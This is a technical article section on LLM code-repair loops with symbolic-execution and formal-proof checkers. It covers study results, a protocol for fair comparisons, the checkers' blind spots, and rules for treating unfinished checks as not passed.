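On a set of 300 harder Python problems, GPT-4 did slightly better when it wrote ten programs and repaired each one once than when it wrote 20 fresh programs, with a success rate 1.05 times as high. When it wrote only two programs and tried ten repairs on each, its success rate fell to 0.97 times the baseline for fresh programs. Replacing GPT-4's explanations of the errors with those of human programmers made more difference, raising the share of successful repairs from 33.3% to 52.6%. Olausson and colleagues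 concluded that models were limited by their ability to work out what was wrong with their own code. A solver's counterexample supplies part of that information but doesn't explain the cause of the error.

The choice of baseline can reverse a result. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, feedback raised the smallest model's success rate by 12.2 points over a single attempt, but the same number of fresh attempts raised it more. The experiment also included a placebo message that the program was wrong, with no details. Real test output beat the placebo by at most 2.6 points, a difference that could be due to chance. *Dr. Boot* (2025), which trained models specifically to repair code, also found that on short Python problems, repair rarely beat writing twice as many programs.

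İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, used a stricter design. It covered 290 cases in which a small model had failed a problem eight times. Each prompt below led to four new attempts, and a problem counted as solved only if a program also passed tests that never appeared in a prompt. (The middle two counts follow from the differences that İşcan reports.)

| Prompt | Cases solved |
|---|---|
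| The original request | 26 |
| The request and the failed code | 8 |
| The request, the failed code and generic hints | 11 |
| The request, the failed code and facts from running it | 26 |

Here the facts did matter, since generic hints in the same format helped much less. But the facts only offset the harm of showing the model its failed code, so the loop did only as well as fresh attempts.

These models had at most 7 billion parameters, and stronger ones do better. Arimbur compared up to four repairs with five fresh attempts on HumanEval:

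| Model | Solved with repair | Solved with fresh attempts | Tokens, repair and fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% | 195,000 and 219,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 86.0% | 155,000 and 255,000 |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% | 102,000 and 223,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% | 112,000 and 231,000 |

The largest model solved four more problems with repair. Arimbur points out that the comparison isn't fully controlled, because the repairs used a temperature of 0 and the fresh attempts 0.8.

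The token counts are less favourable to repair than they look. The repair loop stopped as soon as a program passed, while the other method always wrote five programs, even if the first was right. Llama 3.3 70B used about 280 tokens for each fresh program. If the five-program method had also stopped at the first success, it would have needed roughly 70,000 tokens in total, fewer than the repair loop used.

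Zhang and Kothari's results also suggest that newer models use feedback better. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, kept solving more problems over ten rounds, while two models without extended reasoning often stopped improving after one or two. But the researchers chose the 32 problems because models had failed them most often, and some of those failures were probably bad luck that a second try would have fixed. The study had no comparison group of fresh attempts without feedback, so the effect of the feedback is unknown.

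All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and none of the comparisons used counterexamples from a solver. It is still unknown whether symbolic feedback beats an equal budget of fresh attempts with a current model. SymDec's experiment compared kinds of feedback but had no group that started from scratch.

### Symbolic execution during training

Symbolic execution can also supply training data, so that a model writes better code before any feedback loop begins. Sakharova, Anand and Mezini (2025) tried this with CodeT5, a small model from 2021, in *Integrating Symbolic Execution into the Fine-Tuning of Code-Generating LLMs*. They drew their training problems from a set of 5,000, of which 2,012 had only one test. A program written for one of those 2,012 could only score 0% or 100%, so its score gave little indication of how close it was to being correct.

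CrossHair, a symbolic execution tool for Python, generated inputs that follow different paths through the correct solutions. After unsuitable problems were discarded, 2,402 remained. CodeT5 wrote 100 programs for each, and the new tests sorted these into four groups: programs that didn't compile, crashed, failed a test or passed. A reward model learned to predict the group from the code, and its predictions guided the training of the model that writes programs.

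| | Existing method (CodeRL) | With symbolic execution |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model: correct predictions | 31.0% | 42.5% |
| Code model: problems solved within five attempts | 4.23% | 4.37% |

The reward model clearly improved, but the code model gained only 0.14 points, or three or four of the 2,500 test problems. A second version, with a reward model trained from scratch on the new data, solved only 3.44%, even though its reward model also beat the old one.

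Sakharova and colleagues suggest that poorly tuned training settings or a mismatch between training and test problems may be responsible. Even the better reward model was wrong more than half the time. Since the code model solved so few problems, the experiment provides little evidence about how the method would work with a modern model. It does show that improving the reward model doesn't automatically improve the code model's programs, so a builder has to evaluate those programs directly.

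### A protocol for a fair test

The following procedure avoids the main problems in these studies. It builds on SymDec's single-round experiment and takes its controls from the work on fresh attempts.

1. Save a set of candidates that fail the checker, and start every method from the same set. If the set contains several builds of one function, treat them as a group in the analysis, because they tend to succeed or fail together.
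2. Compare at least four methods: fresh attempts from the original request, repair with a bare statement that the program is wrong, repair with test results, and repair with test results and symbolic counterexamples. A fifth group with fuzzing shows whether the solver is worth the trouble.
3. Give each method the same model, temperature and token budget, counting the tokens that the model reads as well as those it writes. Let every method stop at its first accepted program. Allow the fuzzer as much running time as the symbolic engine.
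4. Keep every case in the denominator, including timeouts, empty answers, programs in the wrong format and candidates that the engine couldn't analyse.
5. Judge the final programs with inputs that the loop never used, preferably from a different tool, and replay every reported difference. The results must stay out of the prompts, a rule that *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* also follows.
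6. Repeat the whole experiment several times, and compare the methods case by case as well as on average.

Equal budgets also matter when evaluating methods that select among candidates. CycleGen, for example, did better than a single attempt but used more than nine times as many tokens.

The case-by-case comparison in step 6 makes better use of a small experiment. In İşcan's study, fresh attempts solved 25 cases that repair with only the failed code did not, and repair solved 7 that fresh attempts did not. The cases where both succeeded or both failed don't show which method is better. If the two were equally good, the other 32 cases should split about evenly, and a split as uneven as 25 to 7 would rarely happen by chance.

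Detecting a small gain takes many candidates. A builder comparing two separate groups would need about 1,160 candidates in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 90.1% to 93.3% at the usual 5% significance level. Comparing the same candidates under both methods usually reduces this number, but a test on 100 candidates can reliably detect only much larger gains.

The results should include the number of accepted programs and the number of those that the final judge found wrong. Suppose each method starts from the same 200 failing candidates (these numbers are invented):

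| | Fresh attempts | Test feedback | Test and symbolic feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the loop | 150 | 160 | 152 |
| Accepted and right | 138 | 144 | 148 |
| Accepted but wrong | 12 | 16 | 4 |
| Wrong, as share of accepted | 8% | 10% | 3% |

Choosing a method by acceptance rate alone (the first row) would be a mistake, because test feedback has the highest rate but also accepts four times as many wrong programs as the symbolic loop. The symbolic loop accepts fewer programs because it rejects some that look correct but are wrong.

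## Deciding what a passed check is worth

Even a loop with a good symbolic checker accepts some wrong programs. Often the engine never examined the path, input or event that triggers the error. The solver is rarely at fault. Some of these gaps are visible in the checker's output, for example when it shows that the check reached its time limit. With others, the output looks the same as if the check had missed nothing.

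### Gaps that the output can show

A function with 20 independent `if` statements has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 paths. SymDec stops at 800 paths, fewer than 0.1% of them, and even ten such statements (1,024 paths) exceed that limit. Comparing two such 20-branch functions path by path would take about 1.1 trillion solver queries. An error that occurs only with one exact combination of all 20 choices lies on a single path, which the engine may never reach.

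Branch coverage can be high even when most paths are unchecked. Two runs, one that enters every `if` and one that enters none, cover 100% of the branches but follow only two of the 1,048,576 paths. SymDec's inputs covered 92.9% of branches, but that figure doesn't show how many paths it examined. The engine tracks which paths it left unfinished, so a builder should include the number of unfinished paths in the final report. KLEE, for example, prints the numbers of completed and partially completed paths when it stops.

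Loops cause a special case of path explosion. Li and colleagues give the example of `while (i < input)`, where KLEE treats every possible number of iterations as a separate path and may never finish. The usual remedy is to stop after a fixed number of iterations, which leaves longer runs unexamined. This function counts how often a value occurs in a list:

```c
uint8_t count = 0;
for (size_t i = 0; i < n; i++)
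  if (data[i] == target) count++;
return count;
```

If a function counts matches in an 8-bit number, which holds at most 255, the count returns to 0 at the 256th match. An engine that stops after ten iterations of the loop never reaches this error. Some tools use the solver to check whether the loop could run again after the bound, and report it if so (this is usually called an unwinding assertion). Others assume that the loop has ended, so the result looks like a complete pass. A builder can find out which a tool does by running it on a function like this one.

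A loop invariant lets the engine pass over a loop without unrolling it, so no bound is needed. But according to Li and colleagues, automatic methods for finding invariants may work only for simple loops, and no method can work for all loops.

The solver can also fail to solve a formula. In SymDec, queries about code that manipulates the bits of a floating-point number can time out, but the failure is at least visible. An engine that instead treats floating-point numbers as exact real numbers gives no such warning. In exact arithmetic, (*a* + *b*) + *c* always equals *a* + (*b* + *c*). With 64-bit floating-point numbers and the values 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the first sum is 0.6000000000000001 and the second is 0.6. A candidate that groups the additions differently from the reference would pass, for the same reason that whole-number arithmetic hides the overflow in the buffer-range check.

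### Gaps that leave no trace

If SymDec's buffer for a piece of text is 32 bytes and the candidate mishandles the 33rd character, the comparison can finish every path and every query without finding a difference. SymDec then reports "no difference" and doesn't mention reaching a limit, because it checked everything in the modelled range. The report should therefore list the buffer sizes next to the verdict. Better still, the program can reject inputs larger than the checker examined, so that it accepts only sizes the check covered. If the program has to accept longer inputs, fuzzing with long inputs is a reasonable but weaker substitute.

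Calls to libraries and files leave a similar gap. Li and colleagues describe three ways for an engine to handle them: a short replacement function, a fuller model of what the call does, or concretization. In concretization, the engine picks one real value for an unknown, such as a length of 16, and runs the actual library function on it, so other lengths go unexamined. An inaccurate replacement function can hide errors in the candidate. If the engine's version of `malloc`, the C function that requests memory, always succeeds, a program that never checks for failure will pass. Comparing two programs doesn't expose the error, because both use the same replacement and appear to work.

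An unsupported call usually stops the path with an error that appears in the log. Because a call with a simplified model doesn't produce such an error, the report should list every replacement function the run used and every value the engine fixed.

The result of concurrent code may also depend on the order in which threads take their steps. Two threads of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, even if neither contains a branch. Suppose two threads each add 1 to a shared counter that holds 5. If both read the 5 before either writes, both write 6 and one addition is lost. A checker that runs one function at a time will pass the function that adds 1, because it is correct when it runs alone.

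Finding such errors takes a tool that models the order of events. Tolmach and Klaus report that Boris Cherny, who leads the coding tool Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalize the code of the Claude Agent SDK in Lean and sometimes in TLA+, a language for describing concurrent systems. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs and race conditions (errors that depend on the order of events). Tolmach and Klaus consider this a good way to find bugs, but not yet a way to determine whether the code is correct.

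Finally, a checker compares only the outputs it is set up to compare. SymDec checks the return value and the memory that the function writes through its arguments. A candidate that gets these right would still pass if it also overwrote a global variable, left a file open, or took ten times as long. Similarly, a contract that is too weak leaves the missing requirement unchecked.

### What SymDec's verdicts establish

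SymDec's results show how often these limits matter in practice. The table combines both collections of functions from the previous section.

| Outcome | Share of all tasks | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Tests passed, comparison complete, no difference | 56.5% | the programs agree on every modelled input, if the engine's models are right |
| Tests passed, comparison partial, no difference so far | about 16% | the programs agree on the pairs of paths that the solver finished |
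| Tests passed, comparison timed out | about 21% | little more than the ten tests do |
| Tests passed, confirmed difference | about 1% | the candidate is wrong |
| Tests passed, other outcome | about 2% | little more than the ten tests do |
| Tests not passed | about 3% | the candidate isn't ready |

About four in ten of the programs that passed all ten tests therefore never had a complete comparison. Timeouts were about twice as common on DecompileBench as on ExeBench, and the tests covered fewer branches on DecompileBench (62.0% versus 87.3%). So a builder who falls back on tests when the solver times out should expect timeouts to be more common where the tests cover less of the code.

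The timeout rate also varies with how the code is compiled. For DecompileBench functions compiled for ARM64 without optimization, 36.1% of tasks timed out. For the other seven combinations of processor and optimization level, the rate was 25.6% to 29.4%.

Running symbolic search for longer seems to help less than one might hope. On ExeBench, an hour of it added little coverage, while the fuzzers gained more in that time. The fuzzer without source code nearly caught up in branch coverage, and the one with source code, which already covered more functions completely, improved further.

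Coverage doesn't show whether a comparison finished. Hu and colleagues reran the comparison on 480 fixed candidates from each collection with different time limits, but they show the changes in verdicts only on a graph. A rough calculation suggests that more time brings modest gains. Sixty times as much time allows about six more independent branches if the work grows in proportion to the number of paths, or about three if it grows in proportion to the number of pairs of paths. A builder can measure the effect directly by doubling the time limit, rerunning the candidates that timed out and counting how many comparisons now finish.

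### Why replay doesn't find missed errors

Replay catches false alarms but not missed errors, because it needs an input to run.

| | The real programs differ | The real programs agree |
|---|---|---|
| Solver returns an input | replay confirms the error | replay dismisses the false alarm |
| Solver finds no input | the error gets through | the pass is right |

Replay works only on the top row. A high rate of confirmed counterexamples is therefore no evidence that the checker misses little.

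Two programs can appear to agree even when the engine's model of them is faulty. To test for this after the engine finishes, the checker can use the solver to generate one concrete input for each completed path, run the real program on it, and compare the result with the engine's prediction. A mismatch means the engine's model is faulty. With a limit of 800 paths, this takes at most 800 short runs per program.

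The second test checks that each real input, such as one produced by a fuzzer, satisfies the path condition of some path that the engine recorded. If an input within the modelled range satisfies none, the engine has missed a path, and the checker should no longer report that exploration was complete. Neither test can prove that the model is right, but when either fails, a builder can fix the cause.

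### How retrying selects for invisible errors

As with Astrogator, the value of a pass depends on how many of the candidates are correct. Suppose the checker accepts every correct program and one wrong program in ten. If 80% of candidates are correct, then out of 1,000 it accepts 800 correct programs and 20 wrong ones, and about 2.4% of the accepted programs are wrong. If only 10% are correct, it accepts 100 correct programs and 90 wrong ones, and the share rises to about 47%. In general, with a share *p* of correct candidates and a share *f* of wrong ones that get through:

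wrong share of accepted programs = (1 − *p*)*f* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The same checker can thus be nearly reliable on easy tasks and close to a coin toss on hard ones.

This calculation extends to a loop if the attempts are independent, meaning that each new candidate has the same chance of being correct and each wrong one the same chance of getting through, whatever happened before. On the hard tasks, where 10% of candidates are correct, more attempts then have this effect:

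| Attempts allowed | Right program accepted | Wrong program accepted | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 9.0% | 81.0% |
| 3 | 24.7% | 22.2% | 53.1% |
| 10 | 46.2% | 41.6% | 12.2% |

The share of accepted programs that are wrong stays at 47%, but the acceptance rate rises from 19% to 88%, so more than four times as many wrong programs reach users. Anyone who tracks only the acceptance rate would miss this increase.

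Real workloads mix easy and hard tasks. If half are easy and half are hard, about 11% of the programs accepted in the first round are wrong. Most easy tasks leave the loop after that round, so hard ones dominate the later rounds, and the share of accepted programs that are wrong rises to about 25% in the second round and 39% in the third. A pass in a late round therefore deserves less trust than one in the first, so the builder should store the round number with the verdict.

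Independence is a strong assumption, and dropping it can change the result in either direction. If the checker missed every error on one task in ten and none on the rest, it would still pass one in ten wrong candidates on the first attempt. It would accept the first candidate on the tasks where it misses everything, so retrying would add no wrong programs there, and it would eventually accept a correct candidate on the others. With unlimited attempts, only 9% of the accepted programs would be wrong, instead of 47%. Astrogator's results partly fit this pattern, since most of its wrong acceptances came from a single task.

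Suppose a program has an off-by-one error that the tests catch and a race condition that no stage can detect. The feedback report describes only the off-by-one error, so the model fixes that, and the next candidate passes with the race condition still there. Because each round removes only detectable errors, wrong programs may pass more often after repair than on the first attempt, so builders have reason to measure that rate separately for first attempts and repaired candidates.

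The direct way to do that is to have a person or an independent tool examine a random sample of accepted programs from each round. The sample has to be fairly large, because even if the examiner finds no wrong programs among 60, the true share of wrong programs could be as high as about 5%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

### What a full proof adds

A full proof covers every path and any number of loop iterations, but until recently it took too much expert work for most software. In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic and the formal verification company Theorem published proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude wrote the proofs.

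The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes widely used software. A fuzz test is a short program that passes arbitrary bytes to part of a library. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains that the system automatically turned existing fuzz tests into formal specifications, and Claude then had to prove that no input of up to 64 MB makes the program fail. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports 239 such proofs, each showing that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.

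The proofs concern compiled machine code, not source code, so a compiler bug can't undermine them. They use a model of RISC-V, an open processor design, and of the parts of Linux that the programs use.

The drawback is the size of the proofs, which total about 180 million lines for Rocq, a proof assistant comparable to Lean. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines for a binary of 18,000 instructions, or roughly 33 lines per instruction. No person has to read the proofs, because Rocq checks every step.

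The work also uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Claude prepared fixes for these bugs. A proof attempt can therefore also serve as the checker in a correction loop, though a failed attempt is harder to interpret than a replayed counterexample.

The proofs leave out much the same things as a complete symbolic comparison. The property is a general rule, so a library that returns the wrong answer without crashing still satisfies it. The proofs also don't cover code that no fuzz test reaches. For one component, Claude went further and proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib follows the published standard for that compression format.

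Anthropic's researchers also point out that most people don't run this machine code. Leip (2026) quotes them in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* as saying that users mostly have x86 or ARM processors and link the libraries against glibc, the usual C library on Linux. The proofs cover RISC-V programs linked against musl, a smaller C library. A proof about one set of instructions doesn't carry over to another, and the difference here is considerable. In Leip's comparison, the musl version of `strcmp`, a function that compares two pieces of text, has 14 instructions and 4 jumps on RISC-V, while the glibc version that runs on Zellic's test processor has 316 instructions and 45 jumps.

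Zellic, a security company, has begun to close this gap with V12. Their first result covers complete runs of an x86 program linked against glibc, from the moment Linux starts it to its exit. Its assumptions are a useful model for what a builder should write down next to any verdict:

- the processor is the same as on the test machine;
- the kernel never refuses a request for memory;
- nothing outside the program interferes with it;
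- nobody has changed glibc's tuning options.

The program must also be single-threaded, and the theorem doesn't rule out a crash during glibc's start-up, before the program's own code begins. Assuming that no such crash happens is the same simplification as assuming that `malloc` always succeeds. Because the assumption is written down, users can judge whether it holds for them.

Even when part of a program has been proved correct, the code around it can contain errors. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* reports that users of HACL*, a cryptography library written and proved in the language F*, more commonly found bugs in the unproved C code around it, such as code that handles the byte order of different processors. Cryspen, which uses HACL* code in its own products, adds that users still have to trust the F* verifier, the translator from F* to C, the C compiler and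 the system libraries. The corresponding parts of a correction loop are the harness, the replacement functions and the code that connects a checked function to the rest of the program. They need ordinary tests on the real machine, even after a complete comparison.

### Which stage catches which error

| Kind of error | Stage that can catch it | Further measure |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax error or unknown name | parser or compiler | in Python, tests that reach every line |
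| Wrong result on ordinary inputs | tests | expected outputs that don't come from the model |
| Invalid memory access without a crash | tests with AddressSanitizer | symbolic execution of the same code |
| Wrong result on rare inputs | symbolic comparison, then replay | more time or smaller functions if the comparison doesn't finish |
| Error after many loop iterations | symbolic execution, up to the bound | a check that the loop can't exceed the bound, an invariant, or tests with long inputs |
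| Error only with large inputs | none, if they exceed the modelled buffers | a size limit in the program itself, or fuzzing with large inputs |
| Mishandled failure of a library or file | symbolic execution, if the model includes failures | tests that make the call fail on purpose |
| Rounding error | a solver with true floating-point operations | tests with extreme values |
| Race condition | none of the usual stages | ThreadSanitizer (a compiler option that detects unsafe simultaneous access to memory) or a model of the order of events |
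| Unwanted change to a global variable or file | comparison, if it includes that output | a sandbox that records every change |
| Right value at the wrong time | comparison of timed traces, or timing analysis | a deadline or exact time in the contract |
| Requirement missing from the contract | none | confirmation by the user, and tests of the contract on wrong outputs |

### Treating "unknown" as not passed

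A builder who counts unfinished checks as passes can make a loop look much better without checking anything more. If SymDec's partial comparisons and timeouts counted as complete, its success rate would rise from 56.5% to about 94%.

If the system accepts a program whenever the checker returns "unknown", it rejects a simple wrong program but accepts an equally wrong one that is too complicated to analyse. Over repeated attempts, the loop then selects for code the checker can't analyse. SymDec apparently doesn't block a candidate when the check times out, so a system that copies its design would need to add a rule that does.

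The following rules prevent both problems:

1. Start every check with the verdict "unknown". Change it to "satisfied" only when the engine has finished every path, the solver has settled every query and the log contains no unsupported call. If the checker itself crashes, the verdict then stays at "unknown".
2. Store the scope with the verdict: the hash of the code, the compiler and processor, the buffer sizes, the loop bounds, the replacement functions and the time limit. A change to any of the first three, or to a library the code calls, calls for a new check.
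3. If more time doesn't let a check finish, divide the function into smaller parts. A check on a smaller range of inputs supports a pass only for that range.
4. If the check still doesn't finish, the loop may ask the model for a version that is easier to analyse, such as one with fixed loop limits. The message should state that the check was incomplete, not that the code is wrong.
5. Report complete passes, partial comparisons and timeouts separately, each as a share of all tasks.
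6. Let a person decide whether to use a program that remains "unknown", and label it "tests passed, comparison unfinished". If it replaces an older program, the two can run side by side for a while, with the old one's results in use and any difference added to the tests.
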